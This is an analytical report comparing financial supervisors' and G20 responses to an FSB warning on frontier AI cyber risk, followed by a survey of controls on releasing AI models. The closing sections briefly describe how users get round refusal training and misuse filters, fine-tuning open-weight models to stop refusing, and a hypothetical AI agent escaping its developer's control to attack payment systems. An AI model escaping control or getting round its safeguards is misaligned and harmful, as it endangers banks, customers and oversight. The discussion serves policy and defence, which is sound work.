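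In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described six kinds of AI agent that brokers were starting to explore, including agents that choose trades and carry them out. If many such agents reacted to bad news in the same way, they could add to forced selling by leveraged funds, a possibility Ruppert did not discuss. The post, which Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) dates to 27 January 2026, states that it creates no new requirements.

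In August, FINRA published *Cybersecurity Effective Practices* (2026), a set of 12 principles for protecting brokers' systems and customers' information. It also sent its members alerts about particular threats, such as fake emails in FINRA's name and a flaw in NGINX, a widely used web server. None of its summaries of the alerts from January to August mentions frontier AI. FINRA's Canadian counterpart, the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), warned investment dealers about frontier AI in its *Cybersecurity Alert*. The SEC followed in October with a plan to check whether financial firms were ready for AI cyberattacks, according to Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*.

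FINRA published its next yearly report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its members had told it they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. FINRA suggested more specific safeguards than before. Agents should have no access to systems that trade, make payments or change accounts, and it should be clear who has the authority to shut them down. A broker that followed this advice could not use the trading agents on Ruppert's list.

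The new report also looks at how private credit, one of Bailey's subjects, affects customers. In the second quarter of 2026, investors in the Blackstone Private Credit Fund asked to withdraw about 10% of its shares, roughly twice what such funds usually allow, Almazora reported. With that many requests and a 5% limit, a customer who asks for $10,000 gets about $5,000 and has to wait for the rest. FINRA's inspectors had found uneven supervision of private credit sales and inconsistent disclosure of how funds value their loans. Withdrawal limits that help financial stability can hurt individual investors, which is one reason to distinguish warnings about financial stability from warnings about harm to investors.

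### OSFI's two bulletins

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, and many private pension plans. Its guidelines are not laws, but it can make a bank that ignores them hold more capital, or it can issue an order that a court can enforce. Like FINRA, it has no authority over the release of AI models.

InvestmentNews drew on a 2024 report that OSFI wrote with Canada's financial consumer agency. The report found that AI use among financial institutions had risen from about 30% in 2019 to 50% in 2023, and projected that it would reach 70% by 2026. OSFI's two 2026 AI bulletins are better evidence of its views when Bailey wrote to the G20.

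The first, OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dates from April. According to The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, OSFI emailed the heads of technology, security and risk at banks and insurers on 29 April, and Reuters later obtained the email through an access-to-information request. OSFI named Claude Mythos, although supervisors rarely name a product.

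OSFI's April bulletin covered much of what Bailey's letter said about cyber risk four months later. OSFI warned that attackers could break into several institutions at nearly the same time if those institutions still patched on fixed schedules. It also expected constant patching to cause outages, and thought suppliers might struggle to keep services running while fixing so many flaws. It concluded that frontier AI accelerated risks to "the broader financial ecosystem" as well as to individual institutions.

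OSFI briefly warned of a risk to financial stability, saying that one kind of attack or one supplier could hurt many banks together, but it did not mention payments, runs or falling markets. Nearly all its advice is for individual banks. It suggests testing patches faster, keeping an up-to-date list of important systems, setting up barriers that stop an intruder moving through the network, and testing recovery plans under realistic conditions. OSFI "expects" institutions to have adequate governance, but says they "can consider" the specific measures.

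The second bulletin, OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), followed in July and is closer to FINRA's concerns. It covers what can go wrong when banks use AI themselves, such as an agent installing faulty code in a live system. It suggests giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, and having people approve its most important actions. OSFI also warned that AI failures could "create correlated impacts across institutions", and advised banks to check how easily they could replace an AI supplier and to keep manual methods ready.

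OSFI recommended that banks use frontier models to decide which flaws to fix first and to speed up patching. The Bank of England warned the same month that this kind of defence could leave many firms dependent on a few AI companies. A bank can act on both only if it can still defend itself when its AI supplier fails.

In *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault advised institutions to follow both bulletins, because last year's best models remain powerful after newer ones overtake them. The autumn's attacks support that advice, since the criminals made do with cheap open models.

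### The rules behind the bulletins

The bulletins explain how older guidelines apply to AI. Guideline B-13, the main one on technology, covers cyber defence, patching, software changes and recovery from failures. OSFI issued it in July 2022, and it has applied since 1 January 2024. Guideline E-21, on operational resilience, dates from August 2024. OSFI gave institutions until 1 September 2026, the day after the FSB published Bailey's letter, to comply fully with E-21. It gave them another year to finish testing their critical operations against severe scenarios.

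OSFI's Guideline E-23 covers model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or treats customers wrongly because a model gives bad answers or staff misuse it. OSFI completed the current version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to AI models and older statistical models. OSFI expects an institution to keep a list of its models, rate the risk of each, have someone review a model before use, and monitor it afterwards.

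E-23 governs a bank's own models, not an attacker's, so a bank could comply fully and still be open to the attacks Bailey described. B-13 and E-21 are more relevant to his warning. Both applied by the time the autumn's attacks were under way, although institutions still had until September 2027 to finish the scenario testing that E-21 requires.

### European, British and New York warnings on cyber risk

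The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, gave the clearest official statement that frontier AI is such a threat. *AI-modellerna hotar finansiell stabilitet* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in June the ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" and issued a formal warning about frontier models. The message reached the Swedish public in July. Sweden's central bank and its financial supervisor, which both sit on the ESRB's board, endorsed it. The supervisor's head, Johan Almenberg, told firms to assume that disruptions would happen and prepare accordingly.

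An ESRB warning is not binding, but at about the same time the European Central Bank (ECB) made a firmer demand. It asked the roughly 110 banks it directly supervises, the largest in the euro area, for action plans by 31 October, Colliander reported. That goes well beyond the measures that FINRA and OSFI invited firms to consider, although a bank can write a plan without fixing anything.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, added a section on frontier AI to its operational resilience web page on 12 June. The section collects the FCA's own statements, guidance from other UK authorities and developments abroad, according to Mondaq (2026). To make firms act, the FCA relies on its existing rules about disruption to important services.

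On 21 May, New York's Department of Financial Services sent two letters to the firms it regulates, which include many of the state's banks and insurers. In one, it warned that frontier models increase the "potency, scale, and speed" with which people can find and exploit flaws, according to Orrick's *NYDFS issues dual advisories on ‘frontier AI’ cybersecurity risks* (2026). Bailey used similar words three months later: "speed, scale and economics". The department asked firms to update their risk assessments and consider replacing outdated systems before such models became widely available.

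In June, Singapore's central bank proposed changes to its technology rules, covering equipment lists, software changes, backups and recovery. Mondaq's summary does not connect the proposals to AI, but they address several of the weaknesses that matter most when patches and attacks come faster.

### The ECB and the Federal Reserve on AI and markets

The ECB published its twice-yearly *Financial Stability Review* on 18 November. Its main concerns were AI, government debt and geopolitical tension, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). The ECB described "extreme market concentration" in American technology shares and warned that a change in the story investors tell about AI "could trigger an abrupt market repricing".

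The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, judged that risks to stability in the euro area "remain elevated", partly because of the area's growing exposure to AI. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB thought trouble raising money and competition from cheaper AI models could undermine AI companies' profits. Such competition could hurt investors even if AI were a technical success.

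The ECB also explained how a fall in American technology companies could hurt European lenders. These companies have begun to sell bonds in euros to pay for data centres, and Xinhua reports that the ECB saw this debt as the euro area's direct exposure to them. A German pension fund, for example, can buy such a bond without the risk that the dollar will fall, but it could still lose money if the borrower gets into trouble.

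In the review's foreword, the ECB warned that rising cyber threats and dependence on a small group of suppliers were increasing operational risk for companies and public authorities. One of the review's three special features covers AI and cyber risk. Another covers the use of AI in finance and the wider economy, and the third covers very large share sales and passive investing, in which funds hold whatever is in an index.

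Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that minutes of a meeting of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee also highlighted AI as a risk to financial stability. The word "bubble" in the title goes further than the ECB's own language about an abrupt repricing. Minutes carry less weight than a formal warning because they record a discussion and contain no instructions to banks.

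Central Banking reported that some members of the committee had suggested raising interest rates by half a percentage point in December. Higher rates would help curb inflation, but they would also make data centres more expensive to finance and reduce the present value of future AI profits. The Federal Reserve could therefore help cause the fall in asset prices that concerns it. It also found record hedge fund leverage in 2026, and large bank exposures to the companies building data centres.

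### The warnings side by side

The table compares the main subjects of each supervisor's statements. A dash means the subject was not a main concern in those statements, though the supervisor may have covered it elsewhere.

| Supervisor | Cyber risk | Valuations | Debt | Suppliers | Firms' own use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey for the FSB, August 2026 | The most immediate concern about frontier AI | Could deepen a market fall | Government debt, private credit and investors' borrowing | A few shared suppliers make attacks more dangerous | Mainly its value for defence |
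| FINRA, December 2025 and December 2026 | Fraud and stolen logins | – | Private credit sold to small investors | One outage could hit many brokers | The main AI concern, especially agents |
| OSFI, April and July 2026 | Faster attacks on several institutions at once | – | – | Strain from constant patching; few alternatives | Agents, faulty code and leaked data |
| ESRB, June 2026 | "Severe", with a formal warning | – | – | – | – |
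| FCA, June 2026 | Resources on frontier AI and resilience | – | – | – | – |
| ECB, November 2026 | Rising threats | An abrupt fall if expectations change | AI companies' bonds and government debt | Heavy reliance on a small group | A special feature |
| Federal Reserve, 2026 | – | A risk to financial stability | Data-centre loans and hedge fund leverage | – | – |

The supervisors that discussed frontier AI and cyber risk agreed that attackers can find and use flaws faster than many firms can fix them. FINRA also raised concerns about dependence on shared suppliers before Anthropic announced Mythos, and OSFI, Bailey and the ECB did so afterwards.

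The supervisors also make similar requests of firms, and most of these requests are not new. They want firms to know what systems they run, patch them quickly, check their suppliers and practise recovery. Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of AI models, but the guidance from FINRA, OSFI and New York contains no similar request. Those bodies wrote to the firms they regulate, which cannot decide what Anthropic or OpenAI releases.

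### Which danger comes first

Investment Executive's *FSB warns of frontier AI threat* and several other reports said that Bailey called frontier AI the most urgent threat to the global financial system. If he meant that, few other supervisors ranked it that high. In November, the ECB gave more prominence to AI valuations and government debt than to cyberattacks. In its second quarterly release of 2026, OSFI (2026) named credit, liquidity and governance as the top risks it was focusing on, although it had told banks in April that frontier AI was transforming the threat they faced.

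Bailey's sentence fits better with what the others wrote if it is read narrowly, to mean that cyber risk is the most immediate of frontier AI's effects on finance. OSFI, the ESRB and New York all treated frontier models mainly as a cyber problem. The ECB's concern about share prices and bonds is about the AI industry as an investment, not what the models can do to a bank's computers.

Much of the remaining difference comes from each body's job. A supervisor that checks banks' defences looks first at cyber risk, while a central bank reviewing markets looks first at prices and debt. The ECB, which does both jobs, demanded plans for cyber risk from its banks in the summer and led its market review with other dangers in November. These positions are consistent, because an attack can come any day, while a fall in AI shares could cost investors much more money.

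Unlike the other supervisors, FINRA concentrated on customers and on brokers' own mistakes with AI, and its statements neither support nor weaken Bailey's claim about the financial system. Mondaq's *OSFI pivots to agile framework for effective management of AI risks*, a report on OSFI's AGILE framework, counts adopting AI too slowly as a risk because a bank could lose business to technology companies. Bailey's letter gives little space to this risk, which a supervisor would miss by telling banks only to be cautious.

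### How independent the warnings are

OSFI, New York, the ESRB and the FCA all acted before Bailey sent his letter, so they could not have been responding to it. They may have influenced the letter, or they and the FSB may have influenced each other. The ECB, the Federal Reserve, OSFI, the FCA and the SEC are all members of the FSB, but FINRA is not. As Colliander noted, the FSB had been discussing cyber risk from AI since the spring.

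The cyber warnings also share sources. OSFI's April bulletin lists AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, advice from the financial industry's FS-ISAC and work by Canada's cyber agency. CIRO repeated Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do. The FCA's page is mostly links to other bodies' work. None of these supervisors appears to have tested a frontier model itself.

This limits how much their agreement proves. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of misleading its users. The chance that five supervisors were all misled would be 20% if they relied on the same test, but about 0.03% if each used a separate one.

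The market warnings draw on a wider range of evidence. The ECB looked at what euro area investors own, and the Federal Reserve looked at American banks and hedge funds. But both have to judge AI companies by the same share prices and similar profit forecasts, so they could easily make the same mistake about whether those prices are too high. They are more reliable on who would lose money if prices fell.

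The supervisors relied on the same tests from the spring to judge cyber risk, but this has become less of a problem since August. The NCSC's November report of AI-assisted attacks and Japan's figures on data breaches are based on real incidents, and neither Anthropic nor AISI took part in measuring those incidents.

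## What the G20 finance ministers did with the warning

Most of these supervisors wrote to the firms they oversee, but Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, who met in Asheville on 31 August and 1 September. In their closing statement they accepted that investment in AI could bring risks to finance, and they favoured using AI to strengthen cyber defences. They did not mention shared suppliers, investors' borrowing or the release of AI models, and they gave the FSB no new work on frontier AI.

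### A meeting about growth, exports and war

The United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, had planned to reduce the G20 to the leaders' summit and the finance track, dropping ministers' meetings on subjects such as energy, health and commerce, according to Daily Dispatch's *US eyes back-to-basics revamp of G20 when it assumes presidency next year* (2025). It ended up keeping some of the other ministers' meetings, including one on innovation.

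Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged governments to raise growth by cutting regulation when he opened the Asheville meeting (Lawrence, 2026, *Bessent urges G20 to 'get back to the basics'*). The presidency's priorities for the finance track were productivity, trade imbalances, government debt, financial literacy, digital assets, work with the private sector and "financial sector issues". AI was not a separate priority, though it could fit under several of these.

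Other disputes took up much of the attention. The United States was six months into a war with Iran, and PBS's *Hosting G20 meeting, Bessent tries to rally allies on Iran* reported that fighting had resumed. It also reported that failed trade talks with Canada had led to higher tariffs. The US Treasury did not invite South Africa, a G20 member, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Treasury invited Russia, whose finance minister attended for the first time since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and European officials refused to be photographed with him.

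According to AsiaOne's *G20 finance chiefs except China back action on distorted trade* (2026), investors were selling government bonds around the world during the meeting, and on 1 September Japan's ten-year yield reached 3% for the first time since 1996. This was one of the dangers in Bailey's letter, but Bessent told reporters that he did not think bond markets were in "any kind of dire situation".

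### The four paragraphs China rejected

China objected to parts of the draft communiqué, the G20's joint statement, which in principle needs every member's support (Jiji Press, *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies*, 2026). The United States, as host, therefore issued a chair's statement, which the host publishes when members cannot all agree. Several G20 finance meetings since 2022 have ended without a communiqué (Brown, *China's objections derail G20 finance statement*, 2026).

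The U.S. Treasury published the statement with a footnote recording that all members present had agreed to it except China, which objected to four of its 17 paragraphs:

- Paragraph 4 covers the world economy, energy supplies, ongoing wars and free passage through the Strait of Hormuz.
- Paragraph 10 calls on countries to end "non-market policies" that worsen trade imbalances, and on those with large surpluses to rely less on exports.
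- Paragraph 11 asks the IMF to monitor these imbalances and policies more closely.
- Paragraph 13 covers debt relief for countries that cannot repay what they owe, many of which have borrowed from China.

Bessent emphasized that 19 members had agreed. The G20 has 21 members, including the European Union and the African Union, so the 19 were all the members except China and South Africa, which was not invited.

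None of the four paragraphs mentions AI, which comes up in paragraphs 5, 6, 7, 15 and 17. China accepted all five, so its dissent does not explain why the ministers asked for so little in them. Such limited requests may have made the paragraphs easy to accept.

### The letter's requests and the ministers' reply

The table compares Bailey's main points with the Chair's Statement. "Softened" means that the ministers raised the subject only in more general terms.

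| Bailey's letter | Chair's Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should make safe model release and deployment a priority | Economies that embrace AI's "responsible development, adoption, and diffusion" will probably lead global growth | Softened |
| Many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing frontier models | Nothing | Absent |
| Frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks | Concern about "exploitation of AI by fraudsters" | Mostly absent |
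| The same models can strengthen defence | Support for using AI "to strengthen cyber resilience" | Taken up |
| Firms should manage software flaws better and be able to rebuild from bare metal | Nothing beyond the phrase about cyber resilience | Absent |
| Firms should prepare for disruption at shared suppliers or at several firms at once | Nothing | Absent |
| AI investments are highly priced and AI companies increasingly own stakes in each other | AI investment may carry "potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks" | Softened |
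| Leverage could deepen a market fall | A commitment to address "potential financial sector vulnerabilities" | Softened |
| Government bond markets are fragile | A promise to "safeguard fiscal sustainability" | Softened |
| Private credit is opaque and prone to liquidity mismatch | Nothing | Absent |
| The FSB is considering what it can do about frontier AI | General support for the FSB, and for its paper on how financial firms adopt AI | Taken up in part |

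Paragraph 5 comes closest to Bailey's warning. In one sentence, the ministers welcomed AI investment for its potential to raise productivity, and recognised the importance of addressing its risks and of using AI for cyber resilience. Because the sentence is about investment, the risks to finance it mentions are most naturally read as losses on data centres and AI companies. The wording could also cover cyberattacks, but a government could do almost nothing about either risk without contradicting it.

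In paragraph 7, "responsible" describes a way of developing AI that will help economies grow. Bailey used the same word when he asked governments to take steps on the release of models, but the ministers did not propose any.

The ministers did assign work on subjects they cared more about. In paragraph 11 they asked the IMF to model what would happen if countries left trade imbalances alone. In paragraph 17 they called on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, to act on virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies "as a priority".

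The ministers also looked forward to FSB work including a survey of how countries are modernising their financial rules, principles for doing so, and a review of how the FSB checks that members follow its recommendations. *Sound Practices*, the paper on AI adoption, covers banks' own use of AI, not attackers' use of it.

Bailey's one request of governments was too vague to give ministers much to adopt. His letter was dated only three days before the meeting, and officials usually negotiate G20 statements over several weeks. The subjects missing from the statement are therefore weak evidence that ministers disagreed with him. But the concern was not new to them, since many of their ministries and central banks sit on the FSB, which had been discussing AI and cyber risk since the spring.

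One of the ministers' requests could make Bailey's harder to meet. In paragraph 16 they called on countries to keep large-value payment systems open for longer, which would speed up payments between time zones. Longer hours would leave engineers less time outside operating hours to install and test patches, but would give banks more time to clear a backlog after an outage. The statement does not discuss either effect.

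### Bessent on AI companies

At the closing press conference, Bessent discussed AI mainly as a problem of public trust. He said AI companies and data centre builders had done a "horrendous job of explaining themselves to the American people" and would have to convince the public that the benefits would not all go to a small group. Hussein and Rugaber (2026), in *Scott Bessent says 19 of the G20 finance ministers agreed*, also reported that he wanted more guardrails to prevent "non-state actors" from building their own models. He expected President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to discuss AI policy later that month.

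Bessent's remark about non-state actors is the closest he came to Bailey's request on model release, but it concerns a different danger. Training a frontier model takes far more money and chips than most criminals have, so they are much more likely to misuse a model a company has already built, as the attackers in the NCSC's November report did. A rule about who may build models would not have stopped those attackers. Bessent may have been speaking loosely and meant misuse as well.

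On 20 September, after talks in New York with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quoted him as saying he wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. Such a system could help banks if, for example, one government learned that an AI agent had escaped its developer's control and was attacking payment systems abroad. But it would deal with incidents after they had begun, and it would cover only two countries. Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

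Bessent was less concerned about AI as an investment. On 22 October he dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" economic risks (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Seven weeks earlier he had recognised in a statement that AI investment might carry financial risks. The two positions are compatible, because investors can lose a lot of money without endangering the financial system. But Bailey was concerned about the system, and a finance minister who rules out systemic risk seems unlikely to make that concern a priority.

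In Asheville, Germany's Lars Klingbeil blamed the Iran war and American tariffs for holding back growth, and Japan's Satsuki Katayama complained about export restrictions on critical minerals. AI regulation came up more at a separate G20 gathering of commerce ministers and business leaders, where the United States argued for a hands-off approach, according to AsiaOne.

### The innovation ministers in Chapel Hill

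That gathering, in Chapel Hill, also in North Carolina, ended on 2 September with a statement by the G20's innovation ministers. John Kirton of the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto concluded in *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (2026) that the finance ministers had largely left AI to the Chapel Hill meeting. This made some sense, since few finance ministers can decide how companies release AI models.

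The innovation ministers did not take up Bailey's request either. Their statement (G20, 2026) covers support for innovation, AI in public services, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. The ministers repeatedly describe the AI they want as "secure and trustworthy", but do not discuss cyberattacks or say what a developer should do before releasing a dangerous model.

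The statement centres on a set of "Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies". Under these, governments should invest in research, help new products reach the market, and make them easier to adopt. To make adoption easier, governments should apply each sector's existing rules and confine new regulation to "novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address".

This approach works reasonably well for a bank's own use of AI, which bank supervisors already oversee, but badly for the release of a general-purpose model, because a model that can write a poem, check a contract and break into a network belongs to no single sector. The principles don't encourage what Bailey wanted, but a government that wanted to regulate releases could still argue that a model's hacking ability is one of the "novel" problems the principles allow for.

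The innovation ministers also called on members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while still allowing for international discussion. Bailey wanted global action because the risks would cross borders. For example, someone using an American or Chinese model can attack an Italian bank, whatever Italian law requires of developers. Italy can strengthen its banks' defences, but it has little control over which models attackers can get.

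The ministers also affirm in the statement that consumers will decide through competition "which AI models best meet their needs". Competition is a sensible way to choose a writing assistant, because the buyer finds out how good it is, but it does not address the problem Bailey raised, in which one customer uses a model to attack a payment system and the losses fall on people who never chose the model.

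### The October meeting in Bangkok

The finance ministers and central bank governors met for the third time that year on 15 October in Bangkok, during the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. Bessent cancelled his trip, citing business at home, and sent two Treasury officials, according to the Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026). The US Treasury said it aimed that week to remove obstacles to growth, make government debt easier to resolve and keep the IMF and World Bank to their core missions.

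The FSB delivered new reports to the G20 that month. 樊 reported that the ministers and governors discussed the economic outlook and financial reform, and supported improving financial regulation and keeping the system stable. Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, then told the meeting that swings in some countries' government bonds and the risk of a fall in AI-related assets had made the financial system more fragile, an argument close to the financial half of Bailey's letter.

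Pan added that modernising financial regulation did not mean loosening it and should not make the system less able to withstand shocks. The remark was pointed, because the American G20 presidency had made deregulation a theme that year. China also had its own reasons to make it, as the two countries were in a trade dispute and Pan did not have to say how exposed Chinese AI companies were.

China's finance minister, Lan Fo'an, called for consensus and "balanced" discussion of economic problems, and offered to help the United States make the leaders' summit a success, according to Yicai's *蓝佛安出席2026年二十国集团财长和央行行长第三次会议 并举行多场双边会见* (2026). Neither Chinese account of the meeting mentions a joint statement or AI-assisted cyberattacks.

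The strongest call in Bangkok for controls on AI came the next day, on a panel outside the G20. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, compared AI to a Formula 1 car that might leave the track and hit people, and asked how to put up barriers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that it was more like racing at night, perhaps without brakes, and that companies should not make these decisions alone. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reports that the panel also discussed jobs. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, compared AI to freer trade, which made countries richer overall but took away many people's livelihoods.

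Georgieva, the head of one of the G20's main advisory bodies, favoured action in her remarks, but they did not commit any government. The barriers she described could have meant rules on jobs, safety or finance.

### Progress on growth, or a failure to act

CADE, a project that follows digital policy, read the Asheville statement favourably. Its *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026) reports that the ministers backed investment in AI and digital assets while stressing the need to manage the risks. The summary is accurate, but "stronger safeguards" in the title is generous. The safeguards that the statement sets out in some detail cover money laundering, fraud and digital assets, and none would make a bank harder to hack.

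Kirton also saw promising progress. He counted 41 commitments in the statement, including 18 on economic policy, six on financial regulation and three on digital matters, and considered six of the 41 ambitious. Many of the commitments had China's support, so he called the meeting partly a success. His count is a good measure of how much the members could agree on, but it is less informative about AI, on which he found only one direct commitment and one related commitment.

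Kanth (2026) was the harshest critic, writing in *Finance*, a publication of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Kanth thought the "streamlining" of the G20 was meant to narrow its agenda to American priorities, and criticised the ministers for ignoring the harm that data centres and job losses could do. Kanth also quoted an analyst who called it "technologically naive" to expect central banks to separate AI's effect on what an economy can produce from its effect on demand. An AI boom does raise both, and companies spend heavily on data centres years before they know how much more their workers can produce. A central bank that mistakes this spending for higher capacity may keep interest rates too low, which would encourage the borrowing that worried Bailey.

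None of these three reviews judged the meeting against Bailey's letter. The ministers accepted his general point that AI carries financial risks, but took no visible action on his request about model release or his worry about shared suppliers. Calling this a failure to act is fair for model release, where governments have to act first and would gain from acting together. It is less fair for banks' defences, because regulators did not need a G20 request to act. The ECB had already asked its banks for action plans, and the SEC announced its checks in October.

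A stronger paragraph with a clear request would have given the FSB a mandate to work on frontier AI and a deadline for reporting back, but Bailey left Asheville with neither. It might not have achieved much beyond that. G20 governments endorsed the Basel III bank capital rules long ago, and in Asheville they were still exchanging updates on how to finish implementing them.

The leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December is the next chance to add one. China has accepted the finance ministers' wording on AI, so the leaders could repeat it without reopening the argument about exports. A request for common rules on releasing models would be much harder to agree on, because it would affect the American and Chinese companies that build most of the models.

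## Controls on releasing AI models and the FSB's own follow-up

A government acting on Bailey's request for "safe and responsible model release and deployment" could build on existing measures. AI companies already test their strongest models, hold some of them back and limit what the public versions will do. They mostly decide for themselves when to do so because, according to Seers's report on the letter, many countries have no system for managing how companies deploy advanced models. By early December, two sets of voluntary promises and one European law covered part of what Bailey asked for.

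### How a company can hold back a dangerous model

Before a developer releases a model, the developer or an outside body such as AISI can test it on tasks that would do harm in the real world, such as taking over a company's network. Testers run the model without its safeguards to see what it can do, and with them to see how easily a user can get round them. The developer compares the results with a limit it chose beforehand and decides whether to release the model, add protections or wait.

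A developer can also give defenders the model before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Suppose software suppliers need 60 days to find and fix the flaws a model can uncover, and their customers need another 30 to install the patches. A 90-day head start protects everyone who patches on time. But if a competitor puts an equally capable model on general sale after 60 days, the customers are exposed for the last 30, however careful the original developer was. The developer also chooses which defenders get the model, so a small bank may receive the patches but be unable to search its own code with the model.

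For the public version, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and usually runs a separate filter to detect misuse. A request to find a flaw in a program looks similar whether it comes from the program's owner or a criminal. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 such requests come from criminals, and the filter blocks 95% of those but also 5% of the honest ones. It would block 95 criminal requests and 495 honest ones, and let five criminal requests through. The developer can turn away fewer honest users by checking who they are and giving known security staff a less restricted version. This does little to stop the illegal resellers who supplied some of the autumn's attackers.

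Incident reports cover problems that the other controls fail to prevent. A developer that sees criminals using its model against payment systems, or loses control of an agent, tells a public authority, which warns the likely targets. In July, attackers needed about 90 minutes to start using the WordPress flaw, so a report that reaches banks after two weeks can only help prevent later attacks.

### Why financial authorities cannot impose these controls

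A bank supervisor's power comes from the licence a bank needs to take deposits. In return for that licence, the bank has to accept inspections and orders. An AI developer doesn't take deposits or sell insurance, so it doesn't need such a licence, and the supervisor has no licence to withdraw.

The supervisor can still tell banks which models they may use and what to demand in their contracts. This gives developers a commercial reason to be careful about what they sell to banks, but it doesn't affect which models criminals choose. Britain's law on critical third parties has the same limit.

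There are good reasons not to give central banks the power to delay a model's release. A delay also affects hospitals, laboratories and software companies, and central banks have neither the mandate nor the expertise to weigh their interests. But central banks know things an AI regulator doesn't, such as which shared suppliers could stop payments at several banks and therefore most need early access to a new model. Sharing this with the officials who deal with AI companies is probably the most useful thing the letter's addressees could do about model release.

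### Models that anyone can download

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds. Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can copy these "open-weight" models and run them privately.

The developer can still test an open-weight model and give defenders an early copy before publishing it, but its control ends at publication. Users can train the model a little further to stop it refusing requests and run it without a filter, and the developer does not see what they do with it. If somebody later discovers that the model is good at hacking into banks, nobody can recall the copies.

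The attackers that the NCSC described in November ran their tools partly on cheap open models, which controls on closed models don't cover, so criminals are already using this gap. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by some months. Controls on closed models give defenders roughly that much extra time, which helps only if they use it to fix their systems.

Open models also have advantages for financial stability. A bank can run one on its own computers to search the bank's code for flaws without showing that code to another company. It can also keep defending itself when an AI supplier has an outage. Banning open models would make banks more dependent on the few large suppliers that worried Bailey. A ban in one country would also achieve little while people there could download models published in another.

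### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September, four weeks after the Asheville meeting, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for some of these controls. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

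The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. This probably matters little, because a serious audit takes longer than a month. A more important limit is that auditors usually check only whether a company tested its model, recorded the results and followed its own procedure. If that procedure allows the company to release a model that is very good at hacking, the company can pass the audit and release it.

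None of the steps with deadlines requires a company to delay a release, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks its reputation but not a fine. The deadlines also apply only to the six developers, none of which is Chinese.

More countries support the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November. Six signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could help banks directly if they reach financial supervisors quickly. The promise on testing is weaker because "where appropriate" gives companies a lot of discretion to skip testing.

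The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on how dangerous a released model may be. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The companies' signatures matter more than the US government's absence because the companies decide when to release their models. Six companies have accepted American deadlines, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not Microsoft.

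### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three measures with legal force. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, four weeks before Bailey's letter. The duties bind any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Developers generally have to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

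Article 55 adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must test it, including by attacking it as a malicious user would, and reduce the risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand that the developer restrict or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

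A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. It lists cyberattacks among the risks they should assess, and gives them two days to report an incident in which their model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Meta refused to sign the code, but the law still applies to the company.

This is the closest existing match to what Bailey asked for, but a developer judges for itself how much risk is acceptable and does not need the Commission's approval before a release. Incident reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These bodies would still have to warn bank supervisors.

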